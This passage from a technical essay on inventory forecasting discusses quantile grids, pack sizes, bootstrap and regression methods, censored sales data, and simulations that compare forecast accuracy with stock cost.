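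A dense grid of quantiles can still miss part of the tail. Wang and colleagues trained two of their forecasting methods at 99 levels, from 1% to 99%. If a forecaster predicted all 99 quantiles of the 20-unit part correctly and weighted them equally, the estimated mean would be 1.07 instead of 1.26, and the estimated fill rate with four in stock would be 54.7% instead of 49.2%. These errors arise because the grid gives the top of the distribution too little weight. A grid at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5% gives both figures correctly. A coarser grid produces larger errors. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained only on levels from 10% to 90% can't reliably predict the 99% quantile.

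Amazon's forecasters moved from two quantiles to nine. The older system predicted the 50% and 90% quantiles and fitted a right-skewed modified gamma distribution through them. The newer one predicts quantiles at 0.5%, 3%, 10%, 26.5%, 50%, 73.5%, 90%, 97% and 99.5%. It draws straight lines between them and assumes exponential tails beyond the outermost levels. It forecasts total demand over chosen spans of weeks, so users don't have to add up weekly quantiles.

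Quenneville-Bélair and colleagues compared the two systems on a year of demand for millions of products. The extra quantiles reduced pinball loss by 1.7% at the 90% level, 0.3% at 95%, 4.7% at 99% and 23.9% at 99.8%. A firm would therefore have benefited noticeably from them if its target was 99% or more, but hardly at all if its target was 95%.

Linear interpolation between quantiles can also mislead when demand is lumpy. The 20-unit part has a 90% quantile of two and a 97% quantile of 20, so interpolation puts the 95% quantile at about 15, but it is actually four. Stocking 15 would raise the expected cost by 14%. For the original part, the same calculation gives 4.1, which is close enough. A firm with a 95% target can avoid the problem by also forecasting the 95% quantile.

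In another test on 10,000 products, Amazon's forecasters weighted each quantile level by how often buyers used it. The best methods using all nine quantiles reduced the weighted loss by 8.2% compared with the old system. Fitting a gamma distribution to two quantiles, as the old system did, but moving the upper one from 90% to 99.5%, reduced it by 6.4%. A better choice of level could therefore achieve most of the improvement without using more quantiles.

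## How pack sizes change which quantile matters

The stock levels so far are for planners who can order single units, but shops often have to order whole packs. Wen, Graves and Ren (2011), in *Ship-Pack Optimization in a Two-Echelon Distribution System*, worked with a US retailer whose warehouses send its 1,500 stores single units, inner packs of six to eight, or cases of 24 or 48. Single units cost more to handle because warehouse staff must cut open cases and pick smaller quantities. Large packs leave the stores with more stock, some of which may not fit on the shelf. They also make the stores' orders larger and less frequent, so the warehouse needs more safety stock.

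That retailer orders enough packs to raise stock to at least the target. If a planner with a target of S units orders packs of Q whenever stock is below S, the stock after ordering can be anything from S to S + Q − 1. A planner one unit short of the target has to order a whole pack and ends up Q − 1 units above it.

### Where the stock ends up

With a target of two and packs of eight, stock after ordering lies between two and nine units, and in the long run each of these eight levels occurs equally often. The levels form a ring, because each unit of demand moves stock down one level until it reaches two, and the next unit triggers a new pack that brings it back to nine. A demand of three, for example, moves stock three places around the ring wherever it started, so if all eight levels are equally likely at one review, they are equally likely at the next.

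Federgruen and Zheng, in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing an Optimal (r, Q) Policy*, credit this result to earlier work, including Hadley and Whitin's 1963 textbook. *Analytic Results for the (Q,r) Policy*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Groningen, gives a proof. The result does not hold in every case. If customers bought a product only in pairs, for example, the stock would reach only every other level.

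The long-run cycle service level is therefore the average of the cumulative probabilities over the whole range:

average service = (F(S) + F(S + 1) + … + F(S + Q − 1)) / Q.

Suppose the example part came in packs of eight, with instant delivery and a review every period, so the protection period is one period long. With a target of two, stock after ordering ranges from two to nine units. The chance of meeting all demand is 90% at two units, 93% at three, 96% at four and 100% at five or more, which averages 97.4% over the eight levels. With a target of four, the average is 99.5%.

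| Pack size | Service with a target of two | Service with a target of four | Cheapest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 4 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 99.0% | 3 |
| 8 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 1 |
| 12 | 98.3% | 99.7% | 1 |
| 24 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0 |

With single units, the two targets give service levels six percentage points apart, and only the higher target meets a 95% aim. With packs of eight, the gap is about two points and both targets meet the aim, so a manager who looked only at service would have little reason to care which one the forecast produced.

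The difference in average stock does not shrink as packs get larger. Average stock after ordering is S + (Q − 1)/2, so with packs of eight it is 5.5 units for a target of two and 7.5 for a target of four. If two planners used these targets, started with the same stock and faced the same demand, they would hold identical stock in three periods out of four. In the remaining periods, the first planner would have two or three units left, while the second would already have ordered another pack and have ten or eleven. With the higher target, the firm orders each pack earlier and pays to hold it for longer.

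These calculations assume that customers wait when the part is out of stock. Shoppers usually don't, and a lost sale leaves more stock after the next delivery than a delayed one. This makes little difference in the example because delivery is instant. But van Donselaar and Broekmeulen (2013), in *Determination of safety stocks in a lost sales inventory system*, found that treating lost sales as delayed ones can cause serious errors in the fill rate, even when the target is 95% or more. The errors were particularly large with long lead times.

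### A lower target for larger packs

The last column of the table follows from a small change to the newsvendor rule. Federgruen and Zheng write the long-run cost of ordering in packs as a fixed ordering cost plus the average of the costs at the Q possible stock levels. The ordering cost doesn't depend on the target. Raising the target from S to S + 1 removes the lowest level from the range and adds a new one at the top, which changes the average cost by

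(cu + co) × average service − cu.

This is the newsvendor formula with average service in place of F(S), so the best target is the smallest one at which average service reaches the critical ratio. For the example part, the critical ratio is 0.95 and packs hold eight units. Average service is 91.8% with a target of zero and 95.5% with a target of one. The best target is therefore one, which means the planner should order only when the shelf is empty.

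One unit is the 85% quantile of demand. A planner who kept using the 95% quantile, four units, would pay an expected 6.94 per period instead of 5.64, or 23% more, even with a perfect forecast. The extra units in each pack already provide much of the protection against shortages that a safety stock would.

Federgruen and Zheng prove that when the order quantity grows by one unit, the best reorder point either stays the same or falls by one. Janssen, Heuts and de Kok (1996), in *On the (R,s,Q) Inventory Model*, report the same pattern for intermittent demand with a fill-rate target. One of their items had a lead time of two periods and demand in 28% of periods, averaging 10.3 units when it occurred. To supply 95% of units from stock, the firm needed a reorder level of 24.2 when it ordered in multiples of five, and 22.2 when it ordered in multiples of ten. The effect is much smaller than for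 the example part because a pack of ten holds less than a typical customer order.

With packs of eight, a target of one unit for the example part meets all demand in 95.5% of periods but supplies only 86.4% of units from stock. A firm that wanted a 95% fill rate would need a target of three, compared with five if it could order single units.

### More of the distribution matters, but less money is at stake

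When the example part comes in packs of eight, the best target depends on an average of eight cumulative probabilities rather than on where a single probability passes 0.95. Forecast errors at lower demand levels can therefore change the target.

Of the two imperfect forecasts compared earlier, A put the 95% quantile at two units, while B put it correctly at four. With packs of eight, a firm that still used the 95% quantile as its target would pay 5.74 with A and 6.94 with B. A would be cheaper because its error in that quantile happens to offset the error of using it as the target.

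If the firm used the average-service rule instead, A would correctly give a target of one, but B would give two. B understates the probability that demand will be one unit or less, so its predicted average service at a target of one is 94.9%, just below the required 95%. That error was harmless when the firm could order single units.

Packs therefore strengthen the case for forecasting more than one quantile, but they also reduce what a firm gains from it. B's mistake costs 0.10 per period, less than 2%. With single units, the difference between the two forecasts was 1.40.

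### Kolassa's evidence from retail

Kolassa discussed packs in his commentary on the M5 competition, which ranked forecasts by pinball loss without considering how stores order. Suppose a product comes in packs of eight and a shop sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack either way. If it has six units, it orders nothing either way. The forecasts lead to different orders only when the shop has four or five units.

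Kolassa knew of no published data on retailers' pack sizes, so he reported those of 929 products at a European retailer he was working with. Stores could order only 168 of them (18%) as single units. The most common pack size was 12 (381 products), followed by single units and then packs of six (159 products). The largest packs held 100 units.

To see how high stock targets for Walmart's products would be, he then forecast the 97.5% quantile of daily sales for each product in each store, using six simple methods. Depending on the method, between 73% and 90% of these quantiles were at most six units, and between 88% and 97% were at most 12. The 90% figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which often understates high demand. Quantiles read directly from past sales scored better in the competition, and 80% of them were at most six units.

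Most of these targets are therefore no larger than a common pack. Kolassa also noted that different methods' forecasts are usually highly correlated, and that a forecast leads to an order only when stock is too low. He inferred that two methods with significantly different scores may still lead to similar stock levels.

This is plausible, but Kolassa did not simulate it, and the packs and the forecasts came from different retailers. His quantiles also cover only one day of demand, so in stores that wait several days between deliveries, fewer targets would be six units or fewer. He acknowledged that a full analysis would need to account for the delivery schedule and combine the daily forecasts correctly.

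The ring argument also qualifies his conclusion. If one method's target is always one unit higher than another's and the pack size is 12, both give the same stock in 11 periods out of 12. In the twelfth, the higher target adds a whole pack, so average stock is still one unit higher. A consistent bias can therefore go unnoticed in most periods and still add to holding costs. Forecast errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low matter less, because early and late orders partly cancel out in average stock.

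Kolassa limited his argument to everyday retail sales. During promotions, demand may be many times the pack size, so accuracy matters again. Walmart runs few promotions, but most retailers rely on them. Aircraft spare parts are another exception, because they "do not come in packs of eight" and are usually much more expensive.

For the same reason, he objected to the studies that the competition's organisers had cited as evidence that small gains in accuracy bring large stock savings. One used a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales, and another dealt with aircraft spares. A third used cost and demand settings that he considered very unrealistic for retail. These studies have little bearing on a supermarket's daily store orders.

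### Better forecasts or better stock rules

Kolassa concluded that a retailer needs to know when to invest in accuracy and when to challenge the constraints on its orders. For the example part ordered in packs of eight, replacing forecast B with the true distribution would save 0.10 per period if the firm already used the average-service rule. With the true distribution, switching from the 95% quantile to that rule would save 1.30 per period. Ordering single units would save a further 1.50, before any extra handling cost.

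Handling costs can offset much of that last saving. Wen and colleagues included these costs when they calculated the best pack size for 529 of their retailer's products. Changing the pack size for about 30 products would have reduced the total cost by 0.3% to 0.4%, mostly at the warehouse rather than in the stores.

Foresight (2023) published seven articles on the wider question under the heading "Does Forecast Accuracy Even Matter?" In *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) simulated inventory control with the M5 data. More accurate forecasts generally reduced inventory costs, but improving the stock policy could reduce them more. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) examined the relationship in more detail in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*.

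In *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, Robette (2023) added business data to the M5 sales records and also simulated replenishment decisions. He found that better accuracy did not guarantee more value and could even reduce it. Forecasts A and B show how this can happen. Under the old stock rule, the correct 95% quantile costs more than the wrong one.

These results depend on the costs and ordering rules in each simulation. In *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters*, Kolassa (2023) therefore argued that firms can judge the value of accuracy only for the decision the forecast serves, and offered a framework firms can use to simulate their own operations. A grocer that orders in packs of 12 and an airline that buys one part at a time could reach opposite conclusions about the value of the same forecast improvement.

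Boylan and Syntetos (2023), in *Why Does Forecast Accuracy Matter?*, returned to their 2006 distinction between accuracy and its implications. They advised firms to check whether their performance measures are appropriate, and gave a four-step process for finding out whether forecast accuracy is to blame when performance declines. Accuracy may not matter at all if nobody uses the forecast to make a decision. Van Hove (2023), in *The Limitations of Forecasts and Plans on Decision Making*, replied that organisational measures improve only when a firm consistently makes good decisions, and that firms had hardly begun to measure how good those decisions are.

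The discussion has since turned to which forecasts to improve. In a late 2025 Foresight article, Robette and Alexandre Warembourg use new simulations to identify the products where a better forecast is most likely to help. Pack size is an obvious thing to check, because a better forecast is much more likely to change the order for a product that sells several packs between deliveries than for one that takes months to sell a single pack.

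## Estimating the quantile directly or reading it from a distribution

A forecaster can produce a 95% quantile by estimating the distribution of demand over the protection period and reading the quantile from it, or by estimating the quantile directly. With either method, the firm can judge the result by its pinball loss at the 95% level alone.

### Fitting a count distribution

The simplest method is to estimate the mean and variance of demand over the protection period, pick a family of distributions, find the member with that mean and variance, and read off the quantile. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (2025) uses a binomial distribution if the variance is below the mean, a Poisson if they are equal, and a negative binomial if the variance is higher.

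The example part has a mean demand of 0.66 and a variance of 1.66, which suggests a negative binomial distribution. Its cumulative probability is 0.92 at two units and 0.96 at three, so its 95% quantile is three, but the correct quantile is four. The firm would pay an expected 4.54 instead of 4.14. More data would not help, because the mean and variance are already exactly right. The error comes from the distribution's shape. Its probabilities keep falling as demand rises, but demand for the part is slightly more likely to be five units than four.

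Standard distributions often fit demand poorly. In *Estimating the Cumulative Distribution Function of Lead-Time Demand using Bootstrapping*, Boylan and Babai describe a test of five of them on 5,000 Royal Air Force (RAF) parts and about 3,000 electronics items. Every distribution failed to fit at least 10% of the electronics items and more than 25% of the RAF parts. A later test on the RAF parts gave more weight to the upper tail, and no distribution achieved a strong fit for more than half of them.

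Assuming a shape for the demand distribution makes the quantile estimate more precise, because every period, including those with little demand, helps to estimate the mean and variance that determine the quantile. Suppose demand really is normal, with standard deviation σ, and the record has n independent periods. A 95% quantile calculated from the estimated mean and standard deviation has a variance of about 2.4σ²/n, while one taken directly from the record has a variance of about 4.5σ²/n. The direct estimate therefore needs 1.9 times as much data for the same precision, and 3.8 times as much at the 99% level.

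For the example part, the two kinds of error add about the same amount to the expected cost when the record is long. The 95% quantile of 60 independent protection periods is the correct four units only 39% of the time, but wrong answers are usually close, and the expected cost averages 4.51, compared with 4.54 for the negative binomial. Five years of data contain only eight separate protection periods, so the 95% quantile is the highest demand on record, and the expected cost averages 5.68. The negative binomial would also do worse with so little data, since 4.54 is its expected cost when the firm knows the mean and variance.

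### Learning from other items

A firm with thousands of items can also use the records of some to improve the forecasts for others. *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items* (2025) sets out three ways to forecast an item whose demand is Poisson. The naive method uses the item's own average, so an item that has never sold gets no stock. The other two first estimate how average demand varies across all items, then combine that estimate with the item's own record.

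Suppose half of a firm's parts have an average demand of 0.1 units per protection period and the other half average two units. If a new part sells nothing in its first period, the chance that it is a slow part is 87%, and its expected demand is 0.35 units. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a 95% quantile of one unit. If the firm instead averages the two possible Poisson distributions, with weights of 87% and 13%, the 95% quantile is two units. The second calculation gives a higher stock because it keeps the 13% chance of a fast seller separate instead of averaging it into a single rate.

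### The Willemain bootstrap

Bootstrapping simulates future demand from past demand, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a family of distributions. *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories* (Willemain, Smart and Schwarz, 2004) introduced the best-known version for irregular demand. Willemain and Smart had already patented it under the title *System and method for forecasting intermittent demand*.

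The program first counts how often demand occurs after a month with demand and after a month without. Starting from the latest month, it uses these frequencies to simulate which months of the lead time will have demand. This accounts for orders that tend to come in runs, as they do for some parts. For example, if demand follows 20% of months without demand and 50% of months with it, a four-month lead time has a 41% chance of no demand when the latest month had none, and a 26% chance when the latest month had some.

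For each simulated month with demand, the program draws a quantity at random from past months with demand. It then alters the quantity slightly, or "jitters" it, so that the simulation can include quantities that have not yet occurred, and adds up the quantities for all the months. After thousands of repetitions, the totals form a distribution, and the planner takes its 95% quantile.

Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015), in *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands*, give the jittering formula. A past quantity X becomes

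1 + INT(X + Z × √X),

where INT drops the decimals and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. If the result is zero or less, the program keeps X. This formula is a poor fit for parts that sell one at a time. A past demand of one unit becomes two or more half of the time, and 1.68 on average, so the simulated total for such a part is 68% too high.

Drawing past months at random causes a smaller error, which arises because the program can pick the same month more than once. With 24 months of history and a seven-month protection period, 62% of simulated totals would repeat at least one month. Boylan and Babai prove that drawing without repeats gives unbiased cumulative probabilities when demand is independent from month to month, and that allowing repeats generally biases them. In their stock simulations, avoiding repeats helped most with short histories, long lead times and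 lower service targets. The bias disappears as the history grows, but demand is less likely to have kept the same distribution over a long history.

### Gardner and Koehler's criticism

Willemain and colleagues tested their method on nine industrial datasets and reported that it forecast the distribution of lead-time demand more accurately than exponential smoothing and Croston's method. In *Comments on a patented bootstrapping method for forecasting intermittent demand*, Gardner and Koehler (2005) replied that the comparison had used the wrong distributions for both of those methods.

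For exponential smoothing, Willemain and colleagues had used the textbook square-root rule, multiplying the standard deviation of a one-month error by √L for a lead time of L months. The rule does not suit exponential smoothing, which is designed for demand whose average level moves. In that case an unexpected unit of demand in one month also raises the level by α, the smoothing parameter, in every later month of the lead time. Adding up these effects gives a multiplier of

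√(L + α × L × (L − 1) × (1 + α × (2L − 1)/6)).

With α at 0.2 and a lead time of six months, this is 3.77 instead of 2.45. The original comparison would therefore have made the smoothing forecast's spread much too narrow and its upper quantiles too low. Gardner and Koehler also objected that Willemain and colleagues had assumed normal demand for both rival methods and left out published improvements to Croston's method.

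The bootstrap may still be accurate, but its reported advantage came partly from being compared with weak methods, so researchers needed to repeat the comparison with stronger ones.

### Simple methods against the bootstrap

Ten years later, Gardner took part in such a comparison with Syntetos and colleagues. They tested the Willemain bootstrap on 4,076 items of costume jewellery with 52 weeks of data and 3,055 electronics spare parts with 48 months. They compared it with exponential smoothing, Croston's method and Syntetos and Boylan's bias-corrected version of Croston's method. For these three methods, they estimated the variance from past errors over the whole protection period and fitted a negative binomial distribution.

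The researchers used the first 24 periods of each series for fitting and the rest to simulate stock under an order-up-to policy, with target cycle service levels of 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. They then compared the service that each method achieved for the same investment in stock. This is fairer than comparing service at the same target, because recommending more stock can always raise service.

On the jewellery, which had a lead time of one week, the bootstrap did slightly better. With $175,000 invested in stock, its cycle service level was about one percentage point higher than that of the other methods. On the electronics parts, which had a lead time of three months, exponential smoothing was about one point ahead at a budget of €40 million, but the bootstrap was half a point ahead at €65 million. The simple methods had fewer unfilled orders at every budget. At €35 million, the value of unfilled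 orders was €1.4 million with exponential smoothing and €2.2 million with the bootstrap.

No method met its targets reliably. All exceeded the 85%, 90% and 95% targets on the jewellery and fell well short of the 95% and 99% targets on the electronics. Exponential smoothing with a 99% target achieved only 95%. Syntetos and colleagues attribute these gaps to errors in estimating the distribution. Timing may be a more specific cause. *On the performance of adjusted bootstrapping methods for intermittent demand forecasting* reports that Teunter and Duncan found in 2009 that service improved considerably when forecasters assumed some demand in the first period of the lead time.

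Syntetos and colleagues concluded that the bootstrap may not be worth its extra complexity. That is a fair reading for cycle service levels, because the differences were small and neither method was consistently better. Smart Software, which owned the patent and licensed the method for the study, said that its commercial product differed from the tested version in several important ways. The researchers' claim that bootstrapping cannot be used directly to meet a fill-rate target is less convincing, because a planner can calculate the expected shortage at any stock level from the simulated totals. The patent itself lists the share of units supplied from stock among its service measures.

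### Distributional regression

The methods so far use only an item's past demand, but the level and spread of grocery demand also depend on price and the day of the week. Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery*, show that a German online grocer's sales of grapes peaked on Mondays, when businesses stocked up, and varied more when they were high. An ordinary regression would predict the Monday peak but add the same safety margin every day.

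Distributional regression models the spread as well as the mean. In the simplest version that Ulrich and colleagues describe, demand on day i is normal with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, where

μᵢ = h₁(xᵢ) and log σᵢ = h₂(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is median demand on the same weekday over the previous month, and h₁ and h₂ are smooth curves the program fits to the data. The forecaster then reads the 97% quantile from each day's distribution. The forecaster can replace the normal with a gamma, Poisson or negative binomial distribution, and a model can use many features at once. All days contribute to both curves. However, the forecaster still has to choose the distribution family, and a wrong choice affects the tail as it does in the simpler method.

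### Quantile regression and boosted trees

Quantile regression doesn't require the forecaster to choose a family of distributions. The forecaster chooses a level, such as 97%, and a formula that turns features into a forecast. The program searches for the formula's coefficients that minimize total pinball loss over past data. The forecaster has to fit the formula again to get another quantile.

Boosted trees replace the formula with hundreds of small decision trees. The program starts with a constant forecast and adds one tree at a time. Each tree divides the past days into groups, for example Mondays with a low price, and moves each group's forecast to reduce its pinball loss. At the 95% level, the program stops moving a group's forecast when about 5% of the group's demands exceed it. In a group of 20 days that is one day, so a single unusual order can determine the forecast. Larger groups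 reduce this risk but may combine days with different demand.

In a year with 300 delivery days, demand should exceed the 97% quantile on only nine. Ulrich and colleagues used 12 features, and nine days provide little data for estimating how each feature affects the quantile. They warn that quantile regression at extreme levels such as 99% can occasionally produce forecasts that are far off.

With plenty of data, estimating a quantile directly can be more accurate than reading it from a learned distribution. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a paper mainly about causal inference, includes a small simulation with 5,000 training observations. A neural network that learned the whole distribution was less accurate than the standard quantile models, including boosted trees, and its error grew at higher quantiles. The paper recommends the standard models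 to anyone who needs only a few quantiles. This was one illustrative run outside inventory control, but it shows that learning a whole distribution doesn't guarantee accurate estimates in the tail, even when the distribution's shape is flexible.

### Quantiles that cross

A forecaster who fits several quantiles separately can get impossible results. Suppose a feature x, such as last week's sales, leads to these two formulas:

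90% quantile = 2 + x

95% quantile = 6 + 0.8 × x.

At x = 10, the forecasts are 12 units for the 90% target and 14 for the 95% target. At x = 30, they are 32 and 30, so the stock for the 95% target would be lower than for the 90% target. This is called quantile crossing. It happens because the two formulas are fitted separately, and it is most likely where the data are sparse or the two levels are close together.

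Crossed quantiles also cause problems for software that converts quantiles into a distribution. In the formula Perez-Diaz and colleagues give for fitting a normal distribution to two quantiles, the standard deviation is the difference between the forecasts divided by the difference between the matching standard normal quantiles. For x = 30 that is (30 − 32)/(1.645 − 1.282), or about −5.5, but a standard deviation can't be negative.

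The easiest way to fix crossed quantiles is to sort the forecasts, which would make the 90% quantile 30 and the 95% quantile 32. Another is to have one model predict the lowest quantile and then an increase of zero or more for each higher one, which prevents crossing. Neither method adds information about the tail. Quantiles read from a fitted distribution never cross, because its cumulative probability cannot fall as demand rises. A planner who uses only one quantile will never see a crossing, but the estimation noise that causes crossings affects that quantile just as much.

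### The e-grocery comparison

Ulrich and colleagues compared distributional and quantile regression on tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat at six warehouses. Each month from September 2016 to August 2017, they trained every model on the previous 12 months and forecast the next month. The grocer aimed for service levels of 97% to 99% because online shoppers can easily go elsewhere, and it treated unsold fresh food as waste after one day. At a target of 97%, a missing unit costs about 32 times as much as a surplus unit.

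For all five products, some version of distributional regression had the lowest cost, up to 25% below that of linear regression. The best distribution differed between products. The Poisson version did badly because it forces the variance to equal the mean. Random forests that predicted the mean and added a constant spread also had much higher costs.

The quantile methods also did very well, and on grapes they came closer to the 97% service target than the distributional models. One of them, a quantile regression forest, was the only model to exceed the target. It finds past days similar to the forecast day and takes the quantile of their demands. A method can come closer to a service target and still cost more, because coverage does not measure the size of shortages or leftover stock.

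The result favours distributional regression, but less clearly than it might seem from the 25% saving, which is relative to linear regression, not the quantile methods. Ulrich and colleagues also compared five distributional models with two quantile models and identified the best distribution by its cost in the test year. A grocer would have had to choose it in advance, and the researchers call for automatic ways to select or combine models. The products also sold fast, with demand for grapes often above 100 packs a day, so the study provides little evidence about parts that sell a few times a year.

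The case for a distribution is stronger for rarer extremes. A quantile forest can't forecast above the highest demand in its training data. *Ensemble-Based Peak Demand Probability Density Forecasting* (2025), a study of electricity demand, argues that a shortage of extreme observations limits even sophisticated quantile methods, so it fits a distribution designed for extremes instead. But its tests go up to the 99.9999% quantile, far beyond any normal stock target.

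### Quantiles of past forecast errors

Many firms already have a forecast of the mean and want to add a safety margin. The forecaster can collect past errors over whole protection periods and add their 95% quantile to the new forecast. With 40 past errors, the 95% quantile is the third-largest. A kernel estimate replaces each error with a small bell curve and averages the curves into a distribution, from which the forecaster takes the quantile. This distribution is smoother and can extend beyond the largest past error, but its tail depends on how wide the forecaster makes the curves.

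Both versions assume that future errors will resemble past ones. They also need many past errors, as the poor results of Croston's method on the RAF parts at the 99% level suggested.

A longer history provides more errors but also more outdated ones. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) studied this problem at the consumer-goods company mentioned earlier in *Beyond recency and magnitude*. They calculated that estimating a 98% cycle service level to within two percentage points takes 188 replenishment cycles, or three to four years of data. The company used one year, but barely 15% of its products had error distributions that stayed similar over three or more years. As the company's forecasting improved, errors for about 90% of products moved closer to zero on average, became less spread out, or both.

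They remove individual errors instead of whole years. For each past error, they measure how much the distribution of errors would change without it, and drop errors whose influence is out of proportion to how representative they are. In a simulation of the following year, this met the service target with 5.1% to 22.6% less average stock than other ways of choosing the history. However, an error with a large influence may reflect a rare surge in demand that will happen again, and safety stock is meant to cover such surges. Testing on one year gives only limited evidence about this risk.

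### Adaptive safety stocks on 153 products

At the same company, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues combined this filter with a distribution fitted to each product's errors. They compared several families using a criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. A good overall fit did not guarantee a sensible tail. Several fitted distributions, especially the lognormal, Weibull and Cauchy, implied stock levels far above what past errors supported, while the gamma gave too little protection. The researchers kept the beta, normal and logistic distributions, which fitted best for 48%, 45% and 7% of products respectively.

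The method also lets the spread of errors grow with the forecast, at a rate estimated for each product, and then sets the safety stock for a 98% fill rate. The company's existing formula used a normal safety factor and scaled all safety stock in proportion to the forecast. The table compares the two methods in a simulation using 2025 demand.

| | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock (units) | 287,704 | 259,334 |
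| Average peak stock (units) | 366,747 | 296,682 |
| Fill rate, all units together | 96.69% | 97.37% |
| Weeks without a stockout | 96.12% | 95.29% |

Average stock fell by 9.9% while the overall fill rate rose by 0.68 percentage points, though it stayed below the 98% target. That fill rate gives more weight to products that sell more. When every product counts equally, the average fill rate fell by 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. Weeks with a stockout became slightly more common, and that change was statistically significant. The company would therefore hold less stock and supply more of its total volume, but run short slightly more often.

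It is hard to say how much of this comes from the fitted distributions. The paper reports that the error filter alone reduced average stock by 7.0%, but also that both methods in the comparison used the filter. Letting the spread depend on the forecast had no significant effect on average stock or fill rate, although it seemed to help the products whose errors varied most with the forecast. The researchers also left out 65 of the company's 218 products because the method lacked data or gave unusable results, including 21 for which the calculated safety stock exceeded a month of sales. The remaining 153 made up 96% of production volume, so the result is relevant to most of the company's output but not to its newest and slowest products.

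### When stockouts hide demand

All these methods need records of demand, but most shops record only sales. If a shop sells out, it doesn't know how many more units customers wanted. Statisticians call such a record censored.

Suppose the example part is stocked to two units and customers go elsewhere when it runs out. Recorded sales then never exceed two, and their 95% quantile is two, so the planner sees no reason to stock the four units that the part needs. Dropping the periods in which the part sold out lowers the estimate further, because only periods with a demand of zero or one remain. Their 95% quantile is one, so the planner cuts the stock to one. If the planner repeats this with the new records, every period with a sale drops out and the target falls to zero.

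The grocer that Ulrich and colleagues studied avoided the problem by recording what customers put in their baskets before telling them what was out of stock. Firms without such records need a correction. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from survival analysis, where researchers often know only that a patient lived at least a certain time.

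Their method splits each sold-out observation in two. Suppose a shop sold out at R units, the current model estimates a 0.90 probability that demand is R or less, and the target is the 95% quantile. Given that demand exceeded R, the chance that it was still below the 95% quantile is (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 50%. The method therefore gives half of the observation's weight to R and half to a very large number, and calculates the pinball loss on both. It then updates the model and recalculates the weights, repeating these steps until the weights stop changing. It treats unplanned promotions in the opposite way, because they raise sales above the normal demand that the firm wants to forecast.

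Ye and colleagues prove that this loss is proper if the weights come from the true distribution and if, given the features in the model, the limits on sales are independent of demand. In practice, the weights come from the model itself, and the independence condition would fail if managers ordered extra stock because of a local event missing from the data. No weighting can recover demand above the most stock the shop ever held. If the example part always has two units in stock, its sales show only that the 95% quantile is at least two.

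The researchers tested the method on two grocery platforms of the Chinese company Meituan, where about a fifth of 27 million records came from products that had sold out. On one platform, the method's calibration error was 0.05, compared with 0.17 for a model trained without the censored records. On the other, the gap was small (0.040 against 0.049). These figures cover the whole distribution, so they don't measure the improvement in the upper quantiles alone.

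Meituan also ran a seven-day trial that randomly assigned products to the new method or the company's existing algorithm. With the same share of products selling out, the new method reduced the overstock rate by 8%. The trial provides rare evidence from real stock decisions rather than a simulation. But the paper doesn't describe the existing algorithm, so some of the gain may come from other differences, such as a better neural network.

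## What stock simulations show about service and cost

Few firms can test a forecasting method on real stock, as Meituan did, so most evidence about service and cost comes from simulations. A simulation replays past demand against the stock that each forecast would have led a planner to hold. In the simplest kind, the planner starts every day with stock equal to the target quantile of that day's forecast. The program subtracts actual demand, then charges a holding cost for each unit left over and a shortage cost for each unit missing. There is no lead time, and leftovers do not carry over to the next day.

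Under these rules, the total cost equals the pinball loss at the target quantile multiplied by the sum of the two unit costs. A forecaster who picks a method for its low simulated cost is therefore scoring methods on a single upper quantile, as Boylan and Syntetos suggested. The closest existing test of the dispute compares that choice with one based on the ranked probability score.

### Nine methods combined on Walmart sales

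Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with 28,903 daily sales series from the M5 data. They forecast each series with nine methods, including two bootstraps, Poisson and negative binomial models, boosted trees, a neural network, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. They then took a weighted average of the nine distributions. If two equally weighted methods give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for no sale, the combined probability is 0.7.

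The researchers used 28 days of sales to set the weights in several ways, then tested the combinations on the next 28 days. Every combination used the same nine forecasts, so any difference in cost comes from the weights. The table shows the total cost for all items divided by total sales. A surplus unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 4, 9 or 19, which gives targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Weights chosen by | Log score | RPS | Cost, 80% | Cost, 90% | Cost, 95% |
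|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the target quantile | 1.89 to 2.21 | 1.12 to 1.13 | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |
| Nothing (equal weights) | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.79 | 1.13 | 1.534 | 2.178 | 2.860 |
| Ranked probability score | 1.80 | 1.01 | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Upper-tail score | 1.79 | 1.14 | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |

Weights chosen by cost gave the lowest cost at every target, 2% to 3% below the cost with weights chosen by the ranked probability score. This supports Boylan and Syntetos, but the gain is small. Equal weights achieved most of it without any scoring.

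The upper-tail score did much worse. Its weights led to costs 10% to 16% higher than those from weights chosen by cost. Wang and colleagues included this score, the censored likelihood score described earlier with a threshold at the 90% quantile, because of Boylan and Syntetos's argument. One likely reason for the poor result is a lack of data, since demand should exceed the 90% quantile on only about three of the 28 days.

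The threshold may also be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues place it at the 90% quantile "of the forecast distributions", which doesn't make clear whose forecasts they mean. If each forecast has its own threshold, the score is no longer proper. For the example part, a forecast of exactly six units would have a threshold of six. Demand would never exceed that, so the forecast would score a perfect zero, while the true distribution would average 0.43. A firm that uses this score should fix one threshold for all forecasts in advance.

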